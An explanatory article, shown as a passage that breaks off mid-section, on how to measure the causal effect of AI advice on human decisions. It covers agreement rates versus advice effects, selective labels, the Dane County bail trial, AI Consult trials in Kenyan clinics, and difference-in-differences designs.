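# Measuring how AI advice changes human decisions in real use

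## When advice changes a decision, and why agreement does not show it

An advisory system is an AI system that gives a recommendation, score or answer to a person who makes the decision. Over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions where judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Hospital software warns clinicians that a patient may be developing sepsis, and people ask chatbots whether to see a doctor or leave a job. In each case the person can ignore the advice, so the system's influence depends on what that person would have decided without it.

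The effect of advice on a decision is hard to measure because nobody records what the person would have decided without it. It is much easier to count how often the person and the system agree, but the rate of agreement can be very different from the rate at which advice changes decisions.

When a tool advises clinicians on whether to refer a patient to a specialist, it first produces its advice, which the clinician may or may not read. The clinician then decides whether to refer the patient, and that decision has consequences. A referral might catch a disease early, or it might find nothing and take up the patient's morning. The process can fail at any step. Liu and colleagues recall a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

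### The advice effect

Statisticians describe the missing decision with potential outcomes, a notation that gives each case one result for every possible condition. For a single visit, D(1) is the decision the clinician would make with the advice, and D(0) is the decision the same clinician would make without it. D equals 1 for a referral and 0 for none. If D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0, the advice caused a referral. If D(1) and D(0) are equal, the advice didn't change the decision, even if the decision matches the advice.

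The advice effect is the difference between the decisions people make with the advice and those they would have made without it. No visit ever reveals both D(1) and D(0), so researchers estimate the effect as an average over many cases and use other cases to stand in for the missing half. They also have to state their estimand, the exact quantity they are after. One candidate is the change in the referral rate, the average of D(1) − D(0). Another is the change in how often decisions match the advice. Writing A for the advice, that is

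Pr[D(1) = A] − Pr[D(0) = A].

The agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the advice whatever caused the match, is the left-hand term alone.

To get the right-hand term, a researcher needs to know what the tool would have advised on visits where no clinician saw its advice. Shadow mode provides this by running the system and recording its advice without showing it to the decision-maker. Hospitals often do this before a launch and call it a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system whose outputs were at first hidden from radiologists and did not influence care. When the whole hospital works in shadow mode, the record contains only D(0) for every patient. Measuring an advice effect requires that some clinicians are shown the advice while comparable clinicians work in shadow mode, as in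 the trial of AI Consult, an assistant for clinicians in Kenya.

### A worked example

Suppose the referral tool shows its advice in 1,000 visits, and the clinicians' decisions match it in 820. In another 1,000 comparable visits, the tool runs in shadow mode, so its advice is recorded but not shown, and comparable clinicians' decisions match it in 760. The agreement rate with the advice shown is 82%, but the advice effect is 82 − 76 = 6 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, since a patient with plain warning signs gets a referral with or without the tool.

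Without the advice, 240 decisions in 1,000 would have differed from it. Only those had room to move towards it, and a net 60 did, which is a quarter. (Chance puts a margin of about 3.6 points on either side of the 6, and a wider one if each clinician contributes many visits.)

The word "net" matters here. Some clinicians may move away from the advice, perhaps because they distrust the tool or because its reasoning prompts second thoughts. If 80 decisions moved towards the advice and 20 moved away, the total is still 820. So is it in a far more turbulent clinic:

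| Moved towards the advice | Moved away from it | Matched either way | Differed either way | Matches with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 760 | 180 | 820 |
| 80 | 20 | 740 | 160 | 820 |
| 240 | 180 | 580 | 0 | 820 |

The same two totals are compatible with 60 changed decisions and with 420. Choosing between the rows takes either an assumption or more data.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who has a default decision for every case. The judge keeps the default when the recommendation matches it and otherwise switches to the recommendation with some probability, which they call responsiveness. Nobody in this model moves away from the advice, so the top row of the table applies and responsiveness in the referral example is 60/240, or 25%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework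 for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in nearly the same way, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that their own choice differs from it. Reliance is undefined when the two match. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies a similar ratio to each case in datasets that lack people's first answers, and sets acceptance to zero wherever the advised group moved away from the AI. This is a defensible way to measure acceptance, but the average then leaves out the movement away from the AI that appears in the lower rows of the table.

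Researchers can ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice, instead of relying on an assumption. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 image assessments. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499, and they then accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those. After seeing the advice, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, they abandoned a correct answer that the AI had supported, although some of these changes may have happened simply because the clinician looked twice. A before-and-after design cannot separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the advice unless another group takes a second look without the advice.

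Individual decisions can also change a lot even when the average barely moves. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* compared the radiation doses that doctors chose before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Most of its tests found no significant average influence, yet the doctors adjusted 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer and 34 of 72 for liver cancer.

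Bail hearings provide a real counterpart to the referral example. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment for a random subset of hearings. The assessment recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings where the judge received it and 69.9% where the judge did not, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

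Their counts also show how much the estimated effect depends on the estimand. When the judge had the assessment, cash bail rose from 43% to 52% of hearings where the tool recommended it and fell from 15% to 11% where the tool recommended a signature bond. These shifts nearly cancelled out in the overall rate, which was 25.2% without the assessment and 25.6% with it.

Some evaluations offer only the agreement rate. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* found that a tool's recommendations matched physicians' choices in 87.8% of cases and called this strong alignment. It also reported Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance. The main problem, however, is that physicians and a tool that draw on the same guidelines will agree far more often than chance even if no physician ever looks at the tool. The paper also reports treatment changes in 68.9% of cases, a more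 relevant measure, but antibiotic treatment often changes anyway as laboratory results arrive.

### Advice offered and advice read

The 6 points in the referral example measure what happened when the tool put its advice on the screen. Suppose the logs show that clinicians opened it in only 400 of the 1,000 visits. The 6 points are then an intention-to-treat effect: the effect of being assigned access to the advice, whether or not anyone read or followed it. If unread advice changes nothing, the whole net movement of 60 decisions must have come from the 400 visits in which clinicians read it. Dividing 60 by 400 gives 15 points per visit with advice read, or in general

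effect where people read the advice = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share who read it.

Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. The calculation uses random assignment as an instrument, meaning something close to random that shifts behaviour and affects the result only through that behaviour. It fails if access alone changes decisions, for instance if clinicians take more care because they know the software logs their choices. It also doesn't measure how the advice would have affected clinicians who left it unopened, who might have responded quite differently if made to read it.

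Comparing the 400 visits in which clinicians read the advice with the other 600 does not reliably show the advice's effect, because clinicians choose when to open it. If they open it mainly when unsure, those 400 visits are the difficult ones and would have differed from the rest even without the tool.

Intention-to-treat effects are usually smaller than effects per use because non-users dilute them, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs the 6-point effect, which reflects how often clinicians actually read the advice. A designer who wants to know whether the advice persuades those who see it needs the 15-point effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting both separately. The two can differ widely when usage is low. In a field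 experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that customer-service agents with access to an AI assistant used it in about 21.5% of chats.

Some experiments measure the effect of receiving one piece of advice rather than another. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), every participant chose a pension portfolio with AI advice, and the experiment varied the recommendation. Participants' choices differed with the recommendations, but by less than the recommendations themselves did. The experiment does not show what participants would have chosen without advice.

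### Outcomes that the decision hides

Outcomes are also hard to use because the decision determines which ones anyone can observe. If a judge detains a man until his trial, no one can observe whether he would have fled if released. This is the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* described it for bail in 2017 and pointed out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases, because judges released those defendants for reasons, some of which were not recorded in the file. Liu and colleagues note that banks have the same gap, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

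*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) describes the resulting problem for models trained on past bail cases. A detained defendant appears in court because he is in custody, which doesn't show whether he would have appeared if released, so the training data have no usable label for him.

Comparing decisions made with and without advice can partly solve this problem. Suppose hearings are randomly assigned, 100 without a risk tool and 100 with one. Without the tool, the judge releases 70 defendants, of whom 63 appear and 7 do not. With it, the judge releases 80, of whom 70 appear and 10 do not, so mistaken releases rise by 3. Mistaken detentions cannot be counted directly, but the difference between the groups can be calculated. Let N be the number of defendants in each group who would appear if released. Random assignment makes N the same in both groups, apart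 from sampling error. The judge then wrongly detains N − 63 people without the tool and N − 70 with it, which is 7 fewer whatever N is. Total errors therefore fall by 4, although the error rate in each group remains unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the general version of this result. It requires that the advice affect the defendant only through the judge's decision, so it would fail if the judge announced the risk score in court and the defendant behaved differently as a result. It also doesn't settle whether a mistaken detention should count the same as a mistaken release, though the method allows different weights. In Dane County, the recommendations raised agreement, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions by this standard.

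### Why accuracy tests and invented cases fall short

Most advisory systems come with evidence of predictive accuracy, but accuracy is a property of the advice, A, and the advice effect also depends on D(1) and D(0). A referral tool could be right in 95% of visits and still be useless if clinicians already get those visits right or overrule the tool in the ones they get wrong. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a perfect tool changes nothing when decision-makers ignore it, and that a weak one might improve outcomes by making decisions more consistent.

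Accuracy on old data also doesn't always carry over to the clinic. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in shadow mode, no better than chance. The researchers traced the failure to differences in patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in image format. After corrections, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. These figures are good evidence about the model but not about its effect on clinicians, who had not yet seen its predictions. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside medical records, treats the causal effect of using a model as the ultimate test.

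Few products have been tested that way. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, and linked only 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials. In 28 of those trials, the main endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate for patients' health.

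In experiments on invented or archived cases, the researcher can randomise the advice and observe D(1) and D(0) in comparable groups, so these experiments are a good way to learn whether an explanation or a change of wording matters. But the size of the effect is hard to apply to practice. How large it can be depends on how often people's own decisions differ from the advice, 240 times in 1,000 in the referral example, and in a laboratory the researcher sets that number by choosing the cases.

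Study participants also often differ from the people who use AI advice in real decisions. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers and found that experts seldom took part, even in tasks that called for expertise, and that available datasets often determined the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 later studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty still used novices, and seven simulated the AI. A volunteer judging a fictional defendant doesn't have a judge's caseload and can't send anyone to jail. This might make the volunteer more or less responsive to advice than a judge, and the experiment can't show which. People's response to advice can also change with repeated use.

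Studies of advice in real use therefore need a credible stand-in for the decision the person would have made without advice, or for the outcome the other decision would have led to. The main study designs differ in where this stand-in comes from.

| Design | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People or cases that chance assigned to no advice |
| Staggered rollout | Groups that had not yet received the system at the same date |
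| Cut-off | Cases just short of the score that triggers the advice |
| Leniency design | Similar cases that happened to go to a stricter or more lenient decision-maker |
| Outage or ban | Decisions made while the system was unavailable |
| Follow-up study | What people planned before asking, or what similar people did without asking |
| Logged randomness | People who asked the same thing and by chance got a different answer |

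## Trials that randomise who receives the advice

In a randomised trial, chance determines who sees the advice, but researchers still choose what to randomise, and that choice affects what can go wrong.

Researchers can randomise cases. A computer randomly decides whether advice is provided for each hearing or visit, so the same judge or clinician works both with and without it. A harsh judge is harsh in both arms of the trial (the group with advice and the group without), so the harshness cancels out. However, a judge who reads risk scores on Monday may notice which defendants score badly and use that on Tuesday, when no score is provided. The advice then influences decisions in the no-advice arm, which trialists call contamination, and the measured effect shrinks.

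The alternative is to randomise professionals, so that each has the advice for every case or for none. What clinicians learn from the tool then doesn't affect decisions in the control arm, unless they talk to colleagues there. However, the estimates are less precise. One clinician's patients are all affected by that clinician's habits, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients of 90 clinicians. With only a hundred or so professionals to divide, the two arms can also differ by chance.

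The bail trial in Dane County randomised cases, while two studies of AI Consult in Kenya randomised clinicians.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County's tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond. At each hearing, the judge had an even chance of receiving the assessment, and the same judge decided cases with and without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 hearings, 948 with the assessment and 943 without. These interim data cover about 40% of the cases the trial enrolled.

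The assessment raised the judge's agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that, without the assessment, the judge departed from what the tool would have recommended in 284 hearings (30%), and that the tool's recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in 195 of those. The net shift is therefore a little under a fifth of the decisions that could have moved towards the tool.

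Contamination is a concern because the same judge worked in both conditions. The analysis assumes that a decision in one hearing doesn't depend on whether earlier hearings came with a score. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only first-arrest cases, so no defendant appears in the analysis both with and without a score. They also cite supporting evidence from an earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues in 2023. But the judge could still have learned the general pattern of the scores, which wouldn't be hard because the formula uses only nine facts. If that happened, the effect on a judge who had never seen the assessment would probably be larger than 5.6 points.

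### Comparing the judge, the judge with the tool and the tool alone

It is harder to tell whether the shift improved decisions, because a defendant's behaviour on a signature bond can be observed only if the judge grants one. This is known as the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision by whether the defendant would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond, and they repeat the analysis for violent crime and missed court dates. Each hearing then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the judge grants a signature bond and whether the defendant would commit a new crime if released on one.

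| | Signature bond | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit no new crime on a signature bond | *a*: correct release | *b*: needless bail |
| Would commit a new crime on a signature bond | *c*: mistaken release | warranted bail |

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be shares of all hearings. Court records reveal *a* and *c* but not *b*.

As in the earlier example with 200 hearings, random assignment makes *a* + *b* the same in both arms, apart from sampling error, so the change in *a* reveals the change in *b*. If a mistaken release counts as one error and a needless bail counts as ℓ errors, then

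change in total loss = (*c* with tool − *c* without) − ℓ × (*a* with tool − *a* without).

The records contain every term on the right, so the data *identify* this quantity, meaning that enough hearings would determine its value. With ℓ = 1, it is the change in the share of wrong decisions. In Dane County, that share did not improve significantly, and neither did needless bail or mistaken releases taken separately. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the same for all three outcomes and within groups by race and sex.

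A comparison with the tool alone needs a further step, because the tool made none of the decisions in the trial. The researchers do have its recommendation for every hearing, including those in which the judge never saw it. When the judge and the tool agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the comparison depends only on the hearings where they disagree.

Take the 943 hearings without the assessment. In 195 of them the judge set a signature bond where the tool would have recommended cash bail, and the records show how those defendants behaved. Suppose, for illustration, that 49 of them committed a new crime, which is close to the 25% rate in the whole sample. Following the tool would have avoided 49 mistaken releases and added 146 needless bails. In another 89 hearings the judge required cash bail where the tool would have recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those 89 would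 have behaved. If none of them would have committed a crime, following the tool would have spared 89 needless bails, and if all of them would have, it would have added 89 mistaken releases. The comparison can therefore end anywhere between these limits:

| Errors by the tool alone, compared with the judge alone | If none of the 89 would have offended | If all of the 89 would have offended |
|---|---|---|
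| Needless bail | +57 | +146 |
| Mistaken releases | −49 | +40 |
| All errors | +8 | +186 |

Such limits are called bounds, and they are wider when more outcomes are missing. The other arm of the trial helps to narrow them. Judges in that arm, who had the assessment, required cash bail against a signature-bond recommendation in only 70 of 948 hearings, so fewer outcomes are missing. Because randomisation gave both arms the same mix of defendants, the researchers can take each limit from whichever arm gives the tighter one.

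Ben-Michael and colleagues' actual estimates resemble the illustration. The tool alone would have imposed significantly more needless bail than the judge, while the difference in mistaken releases was generally not distinguishable from zero. Which decides better therefore depends on ℓ, the weight given to a needless bail relative to a mistaken release. For new crimes, they found evidence favouring the judge when ℓ was at least 1.78. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. They found no evidence favouring the tool at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

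The same bounds can be calculated for any system that can produce a recommendation from the case file, even one built after the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the assessment's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and found that it too would have required bail needlessly far more often than the judge did. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but they could be tested using the same trial.

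They also searched for a rule about when to show the assessment. The best one they found showed it only for defendants with fairly high scores on the first two risks and a flag for violence. This lowered the share of wrong decisions by one percentage point compared with never showing it.

The definition of "correct" has two possible weaknesses. First, it depends only on what the defendant would do on a signature bond. Someone who would commit a crime with or without cash bail therefore counts as a case of warranted bail, although the bail prevents nothing. The analysis by Imai and colleagues separates such people from those whose crimes bail would prevent, but only with stronger assumptions. Second, cash bail is not the same as detention. Some defendants pay and go home, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority has asked for a hold. People in jail have little chance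 to commit a new crime outside, so a few decisions may count as correct releases even though the defendant stayed in jail.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior doctor to ask, see most of the patients. AI Consult works inside the clinics' medical record system. When a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, which returns a colour and a reason. Green means no concern. Yellow lights up a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician does not have to change anything.

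Both studies tested a version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the first half of 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results may not hold for a tool that uses a current one.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it for the rest without showing them its advice. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, then read the notes of 5,666 visits and scored them from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

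The tool averted one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Combined with the percentages, these figures imply that, by the panel's standard, roughly a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error.

In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts finished visits with a red alert outstanding only slightly less often than the shadow-mode group. In response, Penda had respected colleagues coach the clinicians who had the tool, and had managers show each of them how their rate of unresolved red alerts ranked against their peers'. The effect grew after that. The study therefore compares the tool plus coaching with neither, and a clinic that only switched on the software should expect a smaller effect. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff and Penda's were among the authors.

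In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients supplied this information.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health as the main outcome. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They decided against randomising by visit because clinicians could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

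Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which arm each patient was in. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged which events qualified. Selective labels are not a problem for this comparison, because the callers can ask every patient what happened, whatever the clinician decided.

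The physicians also rated the notes of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Patients' health hardly differed between the arms. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the tool.

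### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool. The adjusted figure of 0.77 points the other way.

The likeliest reason is where the patients were. Chance assigned the clinicians, but the patients ended up spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool's arm and 401 to the control arm. Pipeline supplied 90 and 585, and Kawangware 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because they see sicker people, an uneven spread can reverse the overall comparison. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

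| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 49 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse in total, because most of its patients went to the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic largely removes it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

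Differences between clinicians may also have contributed. The trial recorded 196 failures among 103 clinicians, an average of fewer than two each, so a few clinicians with many failures could change the raw rate but have less effect on the adjusted model.

Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. This fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics. The pull is strong because each clinic had only about 12 failures. A table of failures by clinic and arm would be more convincing.

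The adjusted figure deserves more weight because it compares like with like. Further adjustment for patients' age, the time of the visit and similar factors changed it only slightly, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. The main estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (from 13 fewer to one more).

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

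Red alerts are useful for measuring the effect of advice because they appear when the clinician's own draft conflicts with it. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases, leaving 716 in which it did not. Clinicians ignored the advice in just 232 cases, so in at least 484 the panel faulted a clinician who had followed the advice to some extent. Many of these clinicians presumably followed only part of it, for example by adding a missing temperature to the notes but keeping an antibiotic that the alert had questioned.

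Some of the 768 cases of full or partial adherence may not be changed decisions, because an alert can appear while the notes are still incomplete and the clinician may have been about to fill the gap anyway. The shadow-mode group in the study by Korom and colleagues provides a comparison for the period before coaching began. In that period, seeing the alerts made only a small difference to how often a visit ended in red.

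### Better notes without better measured outcomes

Contamination is one possible explanation for the gap between notes and outcomes. Clinicians in both arms shared premises and could discuss cases, but only those in the tool's arm could open it under their own login. A configuration error gave some control clinicians access in 45 visits, about 1% of the control arm, which is too few to hide much of an effect.

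Earlier exposure to the tool could matter far more. Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians had to open it themselves and did so in about 60% of visits. In the 2025 study, which ended on 18 April, half of the clinicians received the second version. The trial began in the same network on 22 April. If it assigned clinicians without regard to their earlier groups, around half of the control clinicians who had been in the 2025 study had just had the tool for eleven weeks. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a public summary of the protocol, describes the two groups without mentioning earlier use. Clinicians could plausibly have kept habits they formed with the tool, since Korom and colleagues found that clinicians triggered fewer red alerts as the months passed.

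But control clinicians who had learned from the tool should also have written better notes, and the difference in notes was large. Earlier exposure may well have shrunk both effects. It doesn't explain why the notes differed and the outcomes didn't, unless clinicians retained what they had learned about treating patients but not what they had learned about writing notes.

Partial adherence fits the pattern better, as a clinician can improve the notes in response to an alert without changing the prescription. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, in the misuse of malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. But some of these comparisons were small. The antibiotic comparison involved 315 patients, and its interval ran from 0.48 to 1.55. Some prescriptions may have changed, since spending on antibiotics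 was 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool, against an average of $3.85 in the control arm. The researchers ran that analysis after the fact, alongside others for different medicines, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The size of the trial is a more serious problem. Its planners chose a size that could detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was an unrealistic effect to expect. The failure rate in the control arm was 2.0%, as they had assumed, although Agweyu and colleagues blame the limited precision partly on a lower event rate than expected.

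By the standard of the earlier study's panel, more than half of visits contained a treatment error, yet treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 in the trial. Most errors evidently do no harm that shows within two weeks, and many coughs and fevers clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Even if errors caused every failure and the tool prevented harmful errors at the same 13% rate as other errors, failures would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.7%, an odds ratio of roughly 0.87. A trial of this size would usually miss such an effect, which lies well within the interval the trial reported. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, with 33 in the whole trial, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

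Some benefits would also appear too late for the trial to record them. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes Njeri, a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect and believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. A baby with an undetected heart defect might seem no worse after 14 days, in which case the trial would have recorded no failure.

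The trial's low power means it could have missed a benefit, but doesn't show that there was one. The better notes would be evidence of a benefit if they reflected better care, and there are reasons to doubt that they fully do. The record system let clinicians copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. In the weeks before the trial, Penda ranked clinicians who had the tool by how many of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and the alert depends on what the notes contain. In the 2025 study, the largest improvement was in history-taking, where a clinician who asks the right question but doesn't write down the answer can look as though they never asked. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that the notes had shifted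 towards what language models rate highly, though a more consistent rater could also find a larger difference.

Blinding stops raters from favouring the tool on purpose, but it doesn't solve this problem, because they still see only the notes, and fuller notes look like better care. The University of Birmingham, which helped to run the trial, announced it under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. That goes slightly further than the evidence, which is mostly about how decisions looked in the notes.

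Still, the improvement was probably not just in the paperwork. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool also made 10% fewer errors in choosing tests, and ordering a test is an action that the system records separately. At least some of the better-rated treatment plans probably reached patients too.

A more direct check is to have someone examine the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics, who saw the same patients, assessed both versions without knowing which came after the feedback. Because they could rely on their own examination, a fuller note alone should have impressed them less. Comparing the draft with the revision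 still mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of taking a second look. Adding a group that revised its plans without feedback could separate the two.

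## Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences

Organisations often introduce an advisory system without running a controlled trial, as courts in Virginia and Kentucky did with risk scores. A hospital group or a company may start with a few sites and add the others as trainers, licences or money become available. In such a staggered rollout, the sites still waiting give some idea of how decisions would have changed without the system.

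Difference-in-differences estimates a system's effect by taking the change over time in a group that got the system and subtracting the change over the same period in a group that did not. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that estimates causal effects without the researcher assigning treatment at random.

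### The estimate and its assumptions

Suppose some clinics get a tool that advises on referrals and others do not.

| | Referral rate before | Referral rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics that got the tool | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
| Clinics that did not | 18% | 21% | +3 points |

The estimate is 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points. Comparing the two groups only after the launch would give 6 points, but they already differed by 2 points before it. Comparing the first group only with its own past would give 7 points, but referrals also rose by 3 points in the group without the tool. The 4 points are an intention-to-treat effect for the clinics that got the tool.

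*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions behind this subtraction. The main one, parallel trends, is that without the tool both groups would have changed by the same amount, so the first group would also have risen by 3 points. The groups can start at different levels. But if a new specialist centre opened near the first group during the study, their referrals would have risen faster even without the tool, and the estimate would include that extra rise in the tool's effect.

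Whether two groups' trends are alike depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. A rise from 18% to 21% is 3 points, or growth of one-sixth. If referrals would have grown by the same proportion everywhere, the first group would have reached 23.3% without the tool, and the effect is 3.7 points. The choice of scale matters more when the groups start further apart. If the first group had started at 40%, it would have reached 43% with the same rise in points and 46.7% with the same proportional rise.

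The estimate also requires that the tool had no effect before its launch (no anticipation). If clinicians postponed borderline referrals because they expected to settle them with the tool, the "before" figure would be too low and the effect would look too large. Finally, clinics with the tool must not influence decisions at clinics without it. Such spillover would shrink the estimate, as contamination does in a randomised trial.

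A change in the referral rate can also hide changes in opposite directions, as the overall rate of cash bail did in Dane County. If researchers can run the tool on old records, and in shadow mode at the clinics still waiting for it, they can instead use the share of decisions that match its advice as the outcome. The same subtraction then estimates how much the tool moved decisions towards its advice.

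### What an event-study plot can reveal

With data from several periods, researchers usually draw an event-study plot. It shows the gap between the two groups in each period, minus the gap in the last period before the launch. Suppose the first group's referral rate was 2 percentage points higher than the second's in each of the four quarters before the launch and 6 points higher in the quarter after. The plot is then flat at zero before the launch and jumps to 4 after it.

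If the gap had instead been −1, 0, 1 and 2 points over those four quarters, it would already have been growing by a point a quarter. Had that trend continued, the gap would have reached 3 points without the tool, which leaves 3 points as the tool's effect. A change in the trend just before the launch may be a sign of anticipation. The plot is little help in detecting spillover, which normally starts only after the launch.

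A flat line before the launch is weaker evidence of parallel trends than it looks. Roth and colleagues note that tests often have little power to detect earlier differences in trend, and that keeping only the analyses that pass can distort the results. Researchers can instead assume a limit on how much the trends differ and calculate the range of effects consistent with it. If the gap between the groups never moved by more than 1 point between quarters before the launch, and the researcher assumes it would have moved by no more than that in the next quarter without the launch, the effect in the first quarter lies between 3 and 5 points, before allowing for sampling error.

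### Why the usual regression can fail

When sites start at different dates, researchers have traditionally used a two-way fixed-effects regression. It allows each clinic its own baseline and each date a shift shared by all clinics, and it estimates a single number for the effect of having the tool. With two groups and two dates, it reproduces the 4 points above. But when start dates are staggered, the estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows with use, which is quite likely for advice that people learn to handle.

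In the following example, the tool raises referrals by 2 points in its first month and by 6 in its second, and nothing else affects them.

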